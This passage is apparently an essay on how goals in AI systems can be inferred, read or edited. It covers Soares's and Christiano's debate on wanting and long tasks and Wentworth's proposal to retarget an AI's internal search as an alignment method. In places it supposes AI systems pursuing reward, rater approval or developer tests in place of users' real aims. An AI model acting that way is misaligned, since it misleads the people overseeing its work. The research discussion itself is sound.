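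*Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses the weakest claim and builds a formal measure on Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. By that standard, the chess table that stores only moves has the goal of checkmate.

Behavior usually fits more than one target, though. Suppose one walker gets 1,000 points for passing through the gate and loses 1 point per step. A second walker gets nothing for passing through. It gains 2 points for each step closer to the gate and loses 2 for each step further away, and it also loses 1 point per step. If both start 30 steps from the gate, a route of n steps earns the first walker 1,000 − n points and the second 60 − n. They rank all routes to the gate in the same order, so both take the shortest. An experimenter could distinguish them by bricking up the gate and telling both walkers that it is blocked. The first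 would stay put, but the second would still walk up to the bricks.

Similarly, nobody could tell from the training mazes whether Langosco and colleagues' network was heading for the cheese or the corner.

A system's beliefs make the inference even harder. An observer who didn't know that somebody had moved a desert ant might conclude that the ant wanted to reach the bare patch of salt where it starts to search.

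Arghal, Chen and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate beliefs from goals by looking inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model given the whole grid as input, find short paths through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Many moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so some apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been mistakes about the layout.

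The reconstructed grid was imprecise. On the largest grids, the better probe labeled the true goal square correctly 87 percent of the time, but only about 7 percent of the squares it labeled as the goal were the goal. The result also supports only the claim that the goal's location can be read from the model's activations. Some trace of the goal is expected there because the goal was in the model's input, and the researchers did not edit that trace to see whether the model would head elsewhere. In some grids, the model also tended to move toward a key that served no purpose, which a single target of reaching the goal square doesn't explain.

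### Soares on wanting and long tasks

In 2023 the researcher Nate Soares proposed defining wanting by behavior alone, making no claim about an AI's internal states. On this definition, an AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

He argued that wanting in this sense is more or less the same thing as succeeding on long tasks, because the real world keeps producing surprises and a system that switched targets after each one would rarely finish anything. He wrote that an AI that succeeds at long, difficult projects without more of this kind of wanting would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise."

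In an earlier comment, Soares explained why such a system can't just follow a plan made in advance. Suppose a research project has 20 experiments, each with four possible results. A complete plan would have to cover 4^20 series of results, or about a trillion. A system that thinks about each result as it comes in has to handle only the series that occurs. As with Block's conversation machine, this is a stronger objection to listing every case than to using a compact rule.

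Soares added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the system's developers trained it to pursue. Humans evolved to want things such as good meals and company because wanting these things led their ancestors to have more descendants. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had not been aiming at descendants as such.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most of X without wanting X. If asked about Y instead, it may use the same skills to pursue Y. He pointed out that language models already work around obstacles when someone gives them a task, but whoever writes the prompt can change what they pursue. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on a kind of wanting that people can't control so easily. Christiano expects more capable systems to be more likely to want reward,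 or something that correlated with reward in training, but he doesn't think this has much to do with long tasks in particular.

Another commenter described a case in which the distant target is outside the system. A person trains an AI for a six-month project by rating each hour of its work on how much it seems to help the project. The AI might then aim only at actions the rater will approve of, while the rater keeps the project on course.

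One commenter then turned the dispute into a prediction that AIs would manage tasks such as writing books with foreshadowing without any general goal-directedness that carries over from one situation to another. The commenter gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025, AI novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from an American bookstore, and, if so, an 85 percent chance that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could write them. Someone objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like," and that this was nearly the whole disagreement.

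Soares began from the observation that AI was bad at long tasks, which is much less true now. Agents complete long software tasks by fixing what fails along the way. This fits his claim, though his definition makes the claim hard to refute, as he partly admitted when he called it almost a tautology. But the agents' success doesn't show that competence at long tasks comes with a general goal. The same agent will fix a bug for one user and build a website for another, because it takes its target from the instructions. So far, the evidence favors Christiano's account. It can't rule out that the agent has one target across all these tasks, such as passing whatever test the developers used to reward it, because in ordinary use that target and the user's usually lead to the same actions.

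### Redirecting a system's internal search

Soares's definition doesn't tell anyone where to find a target or how to change it. A proposal by the researcher John Wentworth requires both. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggests making an AI pursue what people intend by rewiring it directly. The proposal rests on two assumptions:

- The AI develops an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends.
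- The AI develops a general-purpose internal search that can work toward many different targets.

Researchers would then find the concept and the search, and set the concept as the search's target. They would probably have to do this repeatedly during training, before a search with the wrong target became powerful. Wentworth thinks the method would prevent an AI from acquiring a different goal from the intended one, but researchers would still have to choose a good goal. He doesn't consider it robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

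The second assumption needed more defense, and he supplied it in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He defines such a search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. He has two main reasons to expect training to produce one:

- **Searches contain smaller searches.** To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento first. A search that accepts any destination can do both jobs.
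- **Training favors compact solutions.** One general procedure takes up less of a network than a separate procedure for every problem.

A commenter, Ivan Vendrov, disputed the point about compactness. He argued that training tends to favor networks with small weights, which isn't the same as favoring networks with short descriptions. In his experience, developers could shrink large models only about twofold before performance dropped sharply, which suggests the models aren't compact. Vendrov also thought the advantage of nested searches applies only to networks that run the same layers repeatedly, which transformers don't do within a single pass. Transformers do reuse their layers when they write out their reasoning, so this objection is weaker for today's agents. Still, after reading the post, Vendrov thought internal search was more likely than he had before.

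Oliver Sourbut raised a different problem, that the definition is too broad. It would include a formula that takes in a problem of a certain type and returns the best answer without weighing any alternatives. The cart rule u = −0.618(x − r) nearly meets the definition, since it accepts any destination r and produces a good series of pushes. So a system could satisfy Wentworth's definition and be easy to redirect without evaluating outcomes. *Searching for Search* goes further and concludes that researchers don't really know what "search" is beyond familiar examples.

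### Heuristics that serve only one goal

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the researcher Rohin Shah doubted that important AI systems will contain a search of this kind. Search takes a lot of computation, and a network that can perform only 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the quality of the chosen plan would depend mostly on whatever process produced the candidates.

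If Shah is right, changing the target may have little effect. Suppose a walker's learned habits suggest ten good routes to the north gate, and it picks the best one. An experimenter then changes the criterion from reaching the gate to fetching a bucket from a southern chamber. The walker's habits still suggest only the ten routes north, so it picks whichever passes closest to the bucket.

Wentworth answered that search need not mean listing plans and checking them. He gave the example of A*, a standard method for finding paths. For each place it might explore next, A* adds the number of steps taken to get there to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it explores the place with the lowest total. In a maze, the estimate can come from ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line. Suppose the search has reached two junctions after five steps each, one 5 squares east of the start and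 one 5 squares north. If the gate is 10 squares east of the start, the totals are

- east junction: 5 + 5 = 10
- north junction: 5 + √(5² + 10²) ≈ 16.2

The search therefore continues from the east junction. If the gate is 10 squares north instead, the totals swap. Nobody has to redesign the estimate, because the program calculates it from the target's position. Wentworth thinks that many useful shortcuts are like this: they suit an environment rather than one particular goal. For example, someone with little free time should look for a gap in the calendar first, whether they want to shop or see a film.

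Shah then asked whether the search would be the whole system or a tool that another part of the system calls. Wentworth meant a tool, and said that researchers should redirect only the outermost search and leave it free to set its own subproblems. Shah accepted that this might work in a system built that way, but still expected real systems to rely more on what they had learned about their particular tasks.

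They also disagreed about whether a human brain's search could be redirected. Shah expected that even someone who could read and edit the brain would struggle to do it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people already take on very varied jobs, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. He conceded that most people spend most of their time acting on stored solutions.

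Mark Xu, another participant, made the case against redirection with Stockfish. Its search could serve other goals, but the shortcuts that make it fast only help it to win. If somebody told it to maximize the number of pawns it ever has, those shortcuts would stop helping and its endgame tables would be useless. (That particular goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and never gains one. Keeping as many as possible until the end would be a better example.)

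Wentworth largely accepted this about specialized systems, but replied that generally intelligent systems pose most of the risk. Xu countered that general intelligence is still uneven. Humans can pursue almost any goal, but they are far better at seeking status than at making large cubes of iron. A redirected AI might likewise be much worse at pursuing its new goal, and lose out to AIs that nobody had redirected. Another commenter was less worried, because they expected so little competition that an inefficient system with the right goal would be good enough.

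Studies of networks' internals give each side some support. In the Sokoban network, the kernels that extend a path reflect how boxes move and could be used for any target square, as Wentworth would expect. In the maze network, moving the apparent position of the cheese worked less well when the new position was far from the route to the top right corner. We would expect this from Shah's objection, because the network still tended to head for that corner. Neither network is close to general intelligence, so Wentworth's reply to Xu remains untested.

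### Targets without evaluation, and evaluation without targets

A system can have a target without comparing outcomes. A desert ant on a bare salt flat represents where its nest is and gets there by correcting its heading. It doesn't need to consider what would happen if it went somewhere else.

A system can also evaluate outcomes without representing a target. Suppose a maze walker stores the number 0.9^d for each turning, where d is the number of steps from there to the gate. At a junction, it compares 0.59 for a turning 5 steps from the gate with 0.35 for one 10 steps from it, and takes the turning with the higher number. It ranks its actions by their outcomes, but the number 0.59 doesn't represent a gate, since food 5 steps away could have produced the same number.

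| | Compares outcomes while acting | Doesn't compare outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Has an editable target** | Planner with a marked map | Cart controller with a variable r |
| **Has no editable target** | Walker with stored numbers | Wall follower |

So finding or failing to find a target inside a system is not evidence of whether it evaluates outcomes. The earlier cases also differ in how strong a claim about targets they support.

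| System | Outcome | Strongest claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Move-only chess table | Checkmate | Inferable |
| Desert ant | Reaching the nest | Inferable, and probably editable, since experimenters redirected flies through similar circuits |
| Mud wasp | A finished funnel | Inferable at most, given the second funnels and the bells that hit the ground |
| TERMES robot | The planned structure | Editable |
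| Moderately trained rat | Food | Inferable |
| Overtrained rat | Food | Weakly inferable, since it presses even when it doesn't want the food |
| Leela's policy output | Winning the game | Inferable, although some future moves are readable |
| Sokoban network | Boxes on target squares | Readable |
| Maze network | Reaching the cheese | Partly editable |
| Maze network | Reaching the corner | Inferable |
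| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A rhyme | Editable, over one line of verse |

### If there is no target to edit

Any plan to make a system safe by replacing its goal, including Wentworth's, needs a target that can be edited. Only a few of these cases have one, and their targets are simple, such as a blueprint, a position or a word. Nobody has shown in any of them that a concept as broad as "what the user intends" can serve as an editable target.

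An edit that successfully redirects a system may not have changed its goal. According to *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents*, an experimenter can redirect a system with a fixed objective by changing its world model. For example, a planner that always heads for the gate will go wherever its map shows a gate. Mini and colleagues may have redirected the maze network in a similar way, by making it register cheese where there was none. A powerful system redirected this way would still have its original goal, and it may discover that its new belief is false.

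A readable target would be useful even if nobody could edit it. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested checking what a model is aiming at partway through training, then changing the training and starting again if the target is wrong. That would be expensive, but developers could do it before releasing the model.

Other methods don't depend on a target at all:

- **Changing the input.** The original cart rule has no variable for its destination, but the cart still goes wherever somebody moves the mark.
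- **Changing the training.** Developers can include situations in which the intended outcome and its rivals come apart, such as mazes with the cheese far from the corner.
- **Editing a tendency.** Sandmann and colleagues made Leela solve more puzzles by weakening its response to threats, without locating any representation of winning.
- **Looking for warning signs.** Shah prefers methods that still work when researchers can read only fragments of a model's activity. A sign that a model is thinking about making a pathogen would be useful even if nobody could identify its goal.

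Wentworth suggests that if his assumptions fail, the system might not be very dangerous. That would follow only if dangerous abilities require a search that can take on any target, which he presents as a possibility. Some harm doesn't require such a search. For example, a program that deletes every file older than a year will delete a family's only copies of old photographs, and it has no target that anyone could have corrected.
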